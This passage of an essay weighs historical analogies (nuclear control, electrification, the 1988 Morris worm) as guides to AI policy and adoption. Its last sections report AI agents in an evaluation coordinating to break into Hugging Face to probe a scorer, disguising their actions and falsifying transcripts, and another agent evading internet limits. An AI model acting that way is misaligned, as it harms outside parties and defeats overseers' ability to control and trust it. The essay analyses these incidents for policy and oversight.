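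Hatz reports a similar objection from the philosopher Toby Ord, that history doesn't show what would have happened otherwise. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes an episode that illustrates this. In January 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard realised that splitting uranium might start a chain reaction. He wanted to ask two colleagues to keep the idea secret, but a bad cold delayed him. Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all had the same idea within about a week of one another, and Joliot-Curie's team later published its results despite Szilard's appeal. We can't know whether an earlier request would have worked.

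Ord sees something like a natural experiment in the attempts by five major powers to build an atomic bomb during the war. Comparing them helps show which technical obstacles were hardest. But the attempts weren't independent. British scientists pointed out a flaw in the American approach that the Americans had missed for two years, and the Soviet Union had spies in both countries' programmes. The attempts also provide little evidence about international control, which governments negotiated only once in those early years.

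Zaidi and Dafoe concentrate on the United States because historians have written much less about Soviet decisions. If the Soviets had reasons that nobody has documented, anyone studying the Baruch Plan will tend to attribute its failure to American decisions.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives three reasons for relying mainly on nuclear arms control: the dangers are comparable, rival superpowers have a long record of verifying each other's promises, and AI researchers already have intuitions about nuclear deterrence. It acknowledges that no analogy fits perfectly, but argues that using several would fragment a short paper. Relying mainly on one analogy is reasonable in a paper meant to persuade people to act, but as a way to forecast it has the same weakness as relying on Milford Haven. In the conflict test, experts with only one case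 did much worse than those with several. The third reason also concerns what readers find familiar, which has no bearing on whether AI agreements will work.

### Questions without predictions

Hatz defends the comparison by arguing that most of its uses don't require AI and nuclear weapons to be very similar. Nuclear history provides concepts such as deterrence and cautionary examples of failed policies, and it makes bold proposals easier to discuss. The differences can also be useful, because asking why inspectors can find a uranium plant leads to asking whether they could find a data centre.

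Ord makes a similar point when he describes the atomic bomb as "a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land", and says that readers shouldn't treat it as a map. A traveller who reads such an account can learn to ask about rivers without assuming they will be in the same places.

This defence works for questions, but many of the uses Hatz lists are predictions. "A plan that locks in one country's lead will look unfair to its rivals" is a forecast about how governments will react. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction works only if countries can detect a rival's dangerous project and damage it in time, and nuclear history can't show whether they will be able to. Serious people proposed international control in 1946, which makes it easier to propose something similar for AI but doesn't make it more likely to succeed.

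The same events can also support different lessons. Hatz cites a study that found Szilard's campaign for secrecy had limited or unclear success but probably made physicists more aware of the danger. Ord stresses that spies defeated the secrecy, while Zaidi and Dafoe worry that secrecy damages trust and decision-making. All three could be right about the 1940s, and a government would still not know how much AI research to publish.

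### Tests for a sound analogy

The comparison between chips and uranium is one of the more promising, but the claim that chips are the new uranium is too vague to check. To make a sound comparison, its supporters should first say what they expect and by when, for example that export controls will stop a certain country from training a model of a certain size before 2030.

They should then identify what caused the old outcome and look for it in the new case. Uranium controls work partly because bomb-grade material is hard to make. Ord estimates that separating the right kind of uranium used about 60% of the Manhattan Project's budget. The most advanced chips are hard to make too. But Hatz notes two weaknesses that supporters of chip controls concede: chips give off no radiation for inspectors to detect, and a thief can copy a finished model without needing the chips that trained it.

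The cause that an analogy relies on also has to last. After the Second World War, small teams in the United States and the Soviet Union built working centrifuges that separated uranium about 50 times more efficiently than earlier methods, which made a bomb programme cheaper and easier to hide. More efficient training methods would weaken controls on chips in the same way.

A forecaster should also look for cases that turned out differently. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, but the software was easy to copy and foreign companies could write their own, and by 2000 the government had dropped most of the restrictions. Chips are physical goods like uranium, while trained models can be copied like encryption software. A forecast for AI controls as a whole therefore needs both the nuclear and encryption cases, and probably others.

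Finally, the forecaster should remove each case in turn and see whether the answer changes, as it did in the invented example without social networks. An argument from a single episode, such as the 1988 Morris worm, has no cases left after this test, so it depends entirely on whether the same cause is present now.

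## The slow spread of electricity and computers as a guide to AI

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that you could see the computer age "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American companies had by then been buying computers for thirty years, but growth in output per hour of work fell from 3.4% a year between 1948 and 1973 to 1.2% a year between 1979 and 1997 (*Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, Issues in Science and Technology). Economists called this the productivity paradox. Paul David (1990), an economic historian at Stanford, explained it by comparing the computer with the dynamo, the machine that generates electricity. People now use the same history to forecast how quickly AI will change the economy and how much warning they will have of any harm.

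### Why factories waited forty years

Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882. In 1899, according to David, only 3% of American homes, and 8% of those in cities, had electric lighting. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999) puts their share at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929.

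A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine that turned long shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. History News Network says owners built these factories on many floors around the engine, with every belt running at the same speed. At first, many owners who bought electric motors used each one to turn a section of the old shafting, an arrangement called group drive that left the factory much as it was.

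The larger gains came from unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces the change from shafts to individual motors between 1880 and 1930. Unit drive let factory owners arrange machines in the order of the work, on a single floor, in a lighter building that didn't have to hold up heavy shafts. They could also alter one department without stopping the rest.

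Most factory owners had little reason to switch quickly from steam to electricity. Suppose a steam factory costs $100 a day to run and an electric one $70, and paying for a new building of either kind costs another $50 a day. An owner with a sound steam factory will keep it, because running it costs $100 a day and replacing it with an electric one would bring the total to $120. An owner whose factory has worn out must build anyway, and will choose electricity at $120 over steam at $150. Electricity therefore spreads only as old factories wear out or new ones open. If factories last forty years and their ages are evenly spread, only 2.5% need replacing each year.

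Electricity became cheaper after about 1914, and firms invested heavily in new plant in the 1920s. Manufacturing output per unit of capital and labour had been growing by less than 1% a year, but it grew by over 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, so David and Wright looked for causes that affected all of them.

David and Wright found two developments, electrification and the end of mass immigration from Europe, and consider them largely independent. The First World War interrupted immigration, and later laws cut it off. Industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier, so employers hired more carefully and tried to keep their workers. The forty-year delay therefore can't be a property of electricity alone. In *Computer and Dynamo*, David also stressed that such transitions are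 path-dependent, which is a good reason not to assume a forty-year delay for AI.

### The computer boom and the J-curve

Growth in US output per hour recovered from about 1995 and was nearly 3% a year for the next decade. David had published his explanation before the recovery, which is therefore decent evidence for it. But part of the gain came from faster progress in making computers and chips, which did not require other industries to reorganise. After that decade, growth fell back to around 1.5% a year. The surge from electrification had begun an era of high growth that lasted into the 1970s, so a forecast based on it would have greatly overestimated the length of the computer boom.

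Measurement problems explain some of the delay. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson point out that firms adopting a general-purpose technology first invest in things that official statistics mostly leave out, such as new procedures and training. Imagine a firm whose 100 workers make 100 units a day. For a year, ten of them redesign the work, and output falls to 90. Statisticians record a 10% fall in productivity, although the ten were building something valuable. The next year everyone returns to production and output rises to 103, so statisticians record a 14% jump, part of which is the return on the earlier investment. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like a J. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting the hidden investment in computer hardware and software would make US productivity in 2017 about 16%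 higher than the official figure.

The J-curve is a good reason not to dismiss AI just because national productivity figures show little effect from it so far. It doesn't show that a boom is coming, though, since a technology that firms spend years trying to use and then abandon would produce the same early dip.

### From slow adoption to manageable risk

The best-known forecast built on this history is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet, rather than a new species. They expect its main economic and social effects to take decades.

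They separate four processes. For the first three, the AI examples come from Narayanan's World Bank slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, and the electrical examples follow David's history.

| Process | Electricity | AI | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Dynamos and motors | Large language models | Research, computing power |
| Innovation in products | Machines with their own motors | AI code editors | Testing and reliability |
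| Adoption by users | An owner installs motors | People make simple apps with AI | Learning and habit |
| Diffusion through society | Redesigned factories, new kinds of training | Reorganised firms, new laws | Institutions |

The first process can advance quickly while the last hardly moves. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about fifty uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour, such as whether they will commit a crime, and make decisions about them. Most of the organisations involved still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. Caution about adopting newer methods is often justified. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, but it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which revealed the answer in testing but was no use for an early warning.

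The harm that mistakes can cause also limits how fast developers can learn. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because their mistakes can kill people.

The forecast about risk also depends on the claim that most harm comes from using AI rather than developing it. If use spreads slowly, companies, courts and regulators can respond while the damage is still small. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the self-driving firm Cruise, which deployed its cars aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo. They concede that social media went differently, because its harms are hard to trace to a product and regulators were slow to act. They leave military AI out of their analysis.

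Their main policy is resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from shocks nobody can predict. They want defences at the point of attack. A language model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell marketing from phishing, but an email filter can look for suspicious patterns in a phishing email, and a browser can block the fake website it links to. They also want governments to monitor how people use AI, require companies to report failures, and protect whistleblowers.

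In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on freely downloadable models. They argue that enforcement would have to become increasingly harsh because the knowledge has already spread and training costs keep falling. Nonproliferation would also make many products depend on the same few models, so a flaw in one model could expose them all. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that promoting competition and open models could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, but they cautiously recommend doing so as long as governments are ready to change course.

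This argument has a gap, because defenders also adopt technology slowly. A hospital may need years to buy, test and install better security software, for the same reasons it takes years to adopt a diagnostic tool. A criminal doesn't have to go through a purchasing department and can tolerate a program that fails nine times out of ten. Slow diffusion could therefore help attackers even if AI is equally useful to both sides.

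### Objections to the comparison

*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. This is a fair but limited point. Both camps expect a gradual start, so seeing one would not show which camp is right.

AI users mostly don't have to wait for buildings to be replaced, but they do have to reorganise their work. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten, so a model can't learn it by reading, and each firm may have to work out its own uses. The history of electricity therefore supports expecting a delay, but the delay could be shorter than four decades.

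AI might also speed up its own adoption. A motor could not redraw the factory plan, but an AI system might be able to write the software that connects it to a company's records, study how the staff work, and train them to use it. If a system could learn a job as a new remote employee does, the firm would hardly need to reorganise at all. Google claimed in May 2026 that a team of its AI agents had built an entire operating system, a claim that Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) discussed in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter. If agents can do that, they can probably remove some of the technical work of adoption. Persuading a hospital board to trust them, or changing the rules on who is liable for an error, would still take time.

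In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander replies for the AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI develops extremely fast. He expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, and to become capable enough to make the supposed limits irrelevant. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the bottlenecks lie outside the AI system, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design. In a footnote, they accept that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does achieve such self-improvement.

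Readers have also wondered what "normal" rules out. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* objects that Narayanan has described a foreseeable future in which chief executives could hand most of their big decisions to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor say their thesis is "almost tautological" to people who share it, and that a sudden breakthrough in capabilities shouldn't make anyone doubt it, which makes the thesis hard to test with news about AI models.

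The two camps agreed on one test. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in November 2025, they defined "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the normal view will have failed or stopped being useful if anyone develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade. The *AI 2027* authors' median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035. A government that waited for the result of this test would get it too late to prepare.

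Some of their shorter-term forecasts already look doubtful. Both camps thought that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*). OpenAI warns that some results may contain errors, and whether mathematics counts as science is debatable, but the forecast looks too cautious.

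Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found AI nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This doesn't contradict the prediction as worded, because giving to charity isn't clearly against anyone's interests, as Narayanan and Kapoor had noted about an earlier experiment. But their broader idea that trained people are already near the limit of persuasion looks much weaker given this result.

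### Tests that are hard to fail

Makrehchi, who sorted recent decades into four computing revolutions, proposes five ways to tell whether AI is still following the pattern of earlier technologies.

| Test | AI fits the old pattern if | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Forecastability | Simple scaling models keep predicting performance | A danger can grow along a perfectly predictable curve |
| Self-improvement | Systems don't materially improve themselves without human oversight | Developers already use AI to build AI, and "materially" has no threshold |
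| Governance | Audits and incident reports reliably reduce harm | Few people measure the harm |
| Resources | Computing power, energy and data still limit progress | Something is always scarce |
| Absorption | Jobs, schools and laws adapt within years | Only institutions overwhelmed within months clearly fail |

An extreme enough event would cause these tests to fail, but by then nobody would need them. Setting thresholds in advance would make them more useful. For the first test, forecasters could publish 90% ranges for ten future results and count the test as failed if at least three results fell outside their ranges. If the ranges were accurate and the results independent, that would happen by chance only about 7% of the time.

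Makrehchi says that the past contains no true singularities, only rapid changes that institutions eventually absorbed. His examples include the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, crops and diseases across the Atlantic after 1492. Disease and conquest killed most of the Indigenous population of the Americas and destroyed the Aztec and Inca states, and the new institutions that followed belonged largely to the conquerors. If that counts as successful absorption, so would almost any catastrophe that left survivors.

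### How fast is AI spreading?

People who disagree about the speed of AI adoption are often counting different things:

| Measure | Result | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| US adults, August 2024 | 40% | Any use of generative AI |
| US work hours, August 2024 | 0.5–3.5% | Time spent using it |
| ChatGPT, October 2025 | 800 million people a week | Any use within a week |
| ChatGPT's "thinking" models before GPT-5 | Under 1% of users a day | Use of the more capable option |
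| US firms, July 2026 | About 22% | Any use in the business |
| Firms with revenue over $1 billion, 2026 | 40% | Expanding the use of AI agents |

The first two rows come from the same study, which Narayanan and Kapoor use to show how little can be learned from a count of users. The study estimated the resulting rise in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies a gain of about a quarter in each hour of AI-assisted work. It also compared generative AI with personal computers, which only 20% of adults had taken up within three years. But a computer was expensive and a chatbot could be free, so the difference is weak evidence of how hard people found it to change their habits.

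ChatGPT's user count has grown faster than Narayanan and Kapoor's account suggested. They noted in their guide that it had gone from 100 million to only 200 million in a year, a sharp slowdown from its early growth. OpenAI reported 200 million weekly users in August 2024 and 800 million in October 2025, a doubling every seven months, so the slowdown was not the start of a plateau. Most of this use is light, however. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji and colleagues counted 18 billion messages a week from 700 million users, an average of fewer than four per user a day, and over 70% of the messages were unrelated to work.

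Firms have been slower to adopt AI. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of firms using AI in the US Census Bureau's survey rose from about 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. At that pace of half a percentage point a month, the share would reach 50% by early 2031. If it instead follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 100%, it would reach 50% near the end of 2029 and 80% less than four years later.

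Electric motors took ten years to go from supplying 50% of factory power to supplying 80%, so on the second assumption AI is spreading between two and three times as fast. Two survey readings are weak evidence for this, and the comparison favors AI because electricity's share measured how much of the work motors did, while the survey counts a firm if it uses AI at all.

Large firms have adopted AI sooner. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The Census survey includes many small businesses, so both figures can be right.

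Programming is the best place to look for delays after adoption, because programmers took up AI early. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports Demirer, Musolff and Yang's finding that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match. Someone still has to decide what to build, test it and find customers. This strongly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's separation of capability from effect, in an occupation where they might have expected the smallest gap between the two.

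The evidence on jobs is more mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found no general loss of work, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. AI may not explain the whole gap, since technology companies hired unusually large numbers of people during the pandemic. If AI does explain much of the gap, it is seriously harming some workers while most firms still report not using it.

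### Harms that need few users

Slow adoption gives people time to respond only to harms that grow with adoption:

| Harm | Who must use AI first | Time gained if adoption is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Mass job losses in an occupation | Many employers | Substantial |
| Dependence of the economy on a few AI suppliers | Much of the economy | Substantial |
| Unfair decisions about loans or benefits | Banks and public agencies | Some, though one agency can affect millions |
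| Emotional dependence on chatbots | Individuals at home | Little |
| Fraud and cyberattacks | Some criminals | Little |
| A biological attack | One group | Almost none |
| An accident during development | The developer | None |

If the share of American firms using AI doubled, many more jobs would be exposed to it, but the number of terrorist groups able to obtain a model would hardly change. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the danger of bioweapons is real, but argue that attackers would still need materials and equipment, which governments can restrict. That may well be right, but the argument is about laboratories and suppliers, and the history of electric motors provides no evidence for it.

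The last row is the hardest to reconcile with their view. They write in their guide that risks are "realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, as the research group METR reported the following month. An outside company suffered the damage even though no customer had deployed those agents.

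## The 1988 Morris worm as a precedent for AI agents

Two weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, called the break-in the most consequential hack since the Morris worm of 1988. He was speaking at a conference in Las Vegas on 5 August 2026, according to Nextgov's *Hugging Face AI breach is 'most consequential hack' since Morris Worm* (2026). A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without anyone's help.

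Joyce probably meant that the break-in had shown people a new kind of danger, as Morris's worm did, since he also called the break-in a "watershed moment". If so, someone who knew the story of Morris's worm might have seen the break-in coming. If Joyce meant damage, he was wrong, because a single worm, NotPetya, cost companies about $10 billion in 2017.

### A runaway program at Xerox

Worms existed before Morris wrote his. In the early 1970s, an engineer at the research company BBN wrote Creeper, a program that moved from one computer to another on the ARPANET. A colleague wrote a version that sometimes copied itself as well. Another program, Reaper, searched the network for copies of Creeper and shut them down.

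*The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes a larger experiment at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where more than 100 computers shared a network and many sat idle at night. Each worm ran on several machines at once. If one machine dropped out, the others found an idle one and copied the program onto it. Shoch and Hupp used worms to test the network, display a cartoon of the day and place wake-up calls.

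Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running overnight on a few machines, and by morning about a hundred computers had crashed. Restarting a machine didn't help, because the worm took it over and crashed it again. Some machines were in locked rooms. Shoch and Hupp guess that a copy of the program had become corrupted as it moved. They stopped the worm with a command they had built in beforehand because of an "ill-formed but very real concern" about losing control. Later they added a "worm watcher", a program that monitored the network and could shut down any worm that grew beyond a set limit. After the test period the worms ran without trouble, one for over a month.

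Xerox owned all these machines, and a computer had to accept a worm's request before it would run the program. Shoch and Hupp had also left out code that could write to a local disk, while Morris took far fewer precautions.

### November 1988

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released his worm on the evening of 2 November 1988. He wanted to measure the size of the network, according to *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), a commentary from the technology think tank Foundation for American Innovation. But a mistake in the program made it copy itself far too often, and infected machines slowed down until nobody could use them.

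*Computer Security* (1989), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, puts the first sightings of the worm at 9 p.m. Eastern time. An hour later it had reached many sites. The worm relied on flaws in widely used software, on passwords that were easy to guess, and on a convenience feature that let users move between computers without a password. Morris thought about releasing a second worm to stop the first, but decided he had already lost control.

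University programmers, many of whom didn't know each other, analyzed the worm's code overnight, and most sites were clear by Friday evening. Many sites had disconnected from the network, which kept the worm out but also cut them off from the instructions for removing it. The worm destroyed no files, and the mistake that made it so disruptive also made it easy to notice. Experts told GAO that a slightly different version could have erased data or stayed hidden for weeks.

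Most accounts say that the worm infected 6,000 computers, or 10% of the internet, but GAO found no official count. Someone reportedly got the 6,000 by taking an estimate that the worm had infected 10% of the machines at MIT and applying it to the whole network of about 60,000. The 10% is therefore not independent evidence for the 6,000. A Harvard researcher who asked users over the network thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate.

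The same researcher put the cost at between $100,000 and $10 million. The bottom of that range looks too low, because just two laboratories, NASA's Ames Research Center and Lawrence Livermore, estimated their losses at $172,500 in total. These estimates are a very rough starting point for predicting the scale of a future accident.

### CERT and the trial

During the attack, people who found the worm didn't know whom to tell. In mid-November DARPA, the US military's research agency, set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate the response to future emergencies. GAO describes a five-person centre with over 100 specialists on call and no power to make anyone follow its advice.

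According to the Foundation for American Innovation, CERT was officially announced five weeks after the worm, and its first team was four part-time workers, some with no background in security. Its founding nevertheless later became a story about how fast institutions can act. When the Melissa virus spread in 1999, much of the world still had no equivalent team. The foundation's commentary cites research by Rebecca Slayton and Brian Clarke, who concluded that the main difficulty between 1989 and 2005 was getting response teams to trust one another, not the technology.

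GAO also doubted that prosecutors could convict anyone. The closest law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, was untested on worms and didn't define "access". A grand jury nevertheless indicted Morris in July 1989, and a jury convicted him the following January. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. Morris appealed, arguing that he had never meant to do damage. In 1991 the appeals court ruled that prosecutors only had to prove that he meant to get into the computers without permission.

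### Connected first, secured later

People who treat the worm as a precedent usually see a pattern in which engineers connect systems before securing them, those in charge discount the warnings, and institutions appear only after an incident.

The early internet fits the first part well. One database listed about 200 computers on it in 1982, and by early 1989 there were more than 60,000, a doubling roughly every ten months. Each site was responsible for its own security, and often left it to a researcher who ran the computers part-time. A DARPA official told GAO that this decentralised arrangement had given the network the flexibility to grow. Some of the insecurity therefore came from the same arrangement that helped the network grow, not simply from carelessness.

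There had also been warnings before the worm. In an earlier study, researchers had collected over 100 password files and guessed up to 30% of the passwords using little more than the account names. Even after the worm, not everyone acted. In November and December 1988, intruders entered several sites through a different flaw, although programmers at Berkeley had sent out a fix in October. The research company Mitre had installed the fix on many of its computers but not on the one the intruders found. Lawrence Livermore was still waiting for another manufacturer's version. There had been some progress by the following July, but the Los Angeles Times still ran the headline *Computer Network Seen as Still Vulnerable to Viruses*.

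A later worm, Mirai, fits every part of the pattern. In 2016 it took over roughly 600,000 home routers, cameras and other devices, mostly by trying factory passwords that the owners had never changed. Attackers then used these devices to cut large numbers of Americans off from Twitter, Netflix and many other sites. An anonymous researcher had given a clear warning in 2013 by publishing a map of the internet made with about 420,000 poorly protected devices, used without permission. Morris had tried to do more or less the same thing. California passed a law against shared factory passwords in 2018, and a British ban took effect in April 2024.

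The repairs made before the year 2000 don't fit the pattern of ignoring warnings until after an incident. Programmers had warned since at least 1971 that two-digit years could make computers confuse 2000 with 1900. Most organisations ignored them until the 1990s, as the pattern would suggest, but governments and companies then acted before the date arrived. In 1998 President Clinton created a council to coordinate American preparations, and Congress passed a law to encourage companies to share information about their repairs. The Commerce Department estimated that the work cost the United States about $100 billion, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

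Some of that money was probably wasted, since countries that had prepared much less, such as Italy, also had few serious failures. Defenders of the repairs reply that those countries relied less on old custom-built software and that they imported products others had already fixed. Whichever view is right, the institutions were set up before the failures could happen.

This was possible because everyone knew the date, engineers could set a test computer's clock forward and see what broke, and an organisation that neglected its repairs would suffer much of the damage itself. An AI company has no such deadline, and when its agents escape from a test, somebody else may suffer the damage, as Hugging Face did.

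The pattern of rules following incidents probably also looks stronger than it is, because historians write more about disasters than about precautions that worked. It doesn't always hold. Cryptographers, for example, are already replacing RSA, although nobody has built a quantum computer that can break it. The pattern is still a reasonable guess about a new technology when nobody can see a deadline for taking precautions.

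### The breach of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a set of problems called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately, and some of their problems were impossible by mistake. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents made contact with one another and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July.

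The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, although many news reports said they were trying to steal the answers. They could already produce answers without solving the problems, but they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained that way. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had never put such a check in place, so the attack was pointless even as a way of cheating.

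According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), Hugging Face counted tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend and said that the attacker had stolen internal credentials. It saw no sign of tampering with the models it offers to the public. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed related to the test problems, according to Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

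OpenAI took a week to discover what its agents had done. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the dates. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence implicating its own agents, and it said so publicly on 21 July. It described how the agents had worked together in a conference talk on 5 August. The Foundation for American Innovation says that the truth came out in this talk, weeks later, but only these details did.

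This account depends heavily on OpenAI's cooperation. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could examine and could remove confidential information, though they say the removals did not affect their conclusions. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The figures of 1,200 and 700 are therefore approximate.

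Other AI agents had already done something similar. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got around limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). As in late 1988, a widely publicised incident did not prevent another within months.

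### How companies and governments responded

OpenAI says it now monitors its agents' reasoning and actions more closely and isolates its tests better. In August it said it had paused some training for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*), and it announced a broader pause after the September incident. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine the causes of such incidents, with the right to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff.

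Governments have done less. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington in late July to press for a quick release of the company's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation (Axios, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*). On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord has no legal force, much as CERT had no authority. It followed several incidents and a public debate about slowing AI down, so the July breach may have been only one of its causes.

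Schneier, a security specialist, asks why the government hasn't charged OpenAI under the law it used against Morris, whose worm was also an experiment that escaped. Morris, however, deliberately sent his program into other people's computers, and nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI meant its agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. A prosecutor might therefore fail even under the broad reading of the law that the court adopted in 1991. Congress wrote the law for people who break into computers, and it's unclear how a court would apply it when an AI system chose the target.

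### The worm and the agents compared

| | Morris worm, 1988 | OpenAI's agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A student's experiment | A company's test of its models |
| Human intent | To measure the network | To measure hacking ability |
| Speed | Many sites within an hour | About three days from first contact to attack |
| Reach | Perhaps 1,000–6,000 computers | Hugging Face and several other services |
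| Shared weakness | The same software on most computers | Similar agents with similar impossible problems |
| New actions | None beyond what Morris had written | Agents made plans and divided the work |
| Who could stop it | Each site, for its own computers | OpenAI, for all its agents, once it noticed |

The worm was faster, so speed is not a danger unique to AI. The worm was also easier to notice, because the infected computers almost stopped working.

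The agents differed most in their ability to try something new. In June, a month before the breach, the security specialist Gary McGraw told Fortune (2026) that each earlier worm had relied on one particular bug, whereas an AI-driven worm could look for any bug. This slightly understates the Morris worm, which had four ways of spreading, but Morris had written all four. Once programmers understood them, they knew everything the worm could do. Hugging Face's defenders couldn't assume that an attacker would repeat what it had done an hour earlier.

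Shared weaknesses mattered in both cases, though in different ways. About three quarters of the computers on the internet in 1988 ran some version of Unix, so a flaw in one often affected thousands. In 2026, the shared weakness was in how the agents behaved. According to Forlini, 93% of the problems they discussed with each other came from the hardest 22%. Many copies of a few models met similar obstacles, and hundreds of them ended up with the same bad plan.

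OpenAI, like Xerox, was in a much better position to stop its program than Morris was, because it ran all the agents itself. But Shoch and Hupp knew to use their stop command because they walked into a building full of crashed computers, while OpenAI didn't know it had anything to stop. The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and the investigators couldn't find out why so many had ended at once.

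### What the history predicted

Someone who in December 2025 had used only the Morris worm to forecast the first famous accident with AI agents would have been roughly right. They would have expected an experiment without malicious intent, run by people who underestimated their own program, followed by confusion about who was responsible and then a new arrangement with few powers.

They would also have wrongly expected a program that copied itself onto thousands of other people's computers. OpenAI had launched the agents itself, and most of the damage was at one company. They would have had no reason to expect cooperation or deceit. Morris had programmed his worm to cover its tracks, whereas the agents worked out for themselves that they should disguise what they had done. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained small falsified passages.

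The precedent also understates how many institutions already existed to respond to the 2026 attack. The Morris worm's victims had nobody to call in 1988, whereas Hugging Face could report the 2026 attack to the FBI, and METR had staff inside OpenAI about two weeks after it ended. These institutions helped explain the incident but did not prevent it.

### Who made the comparison before 2026

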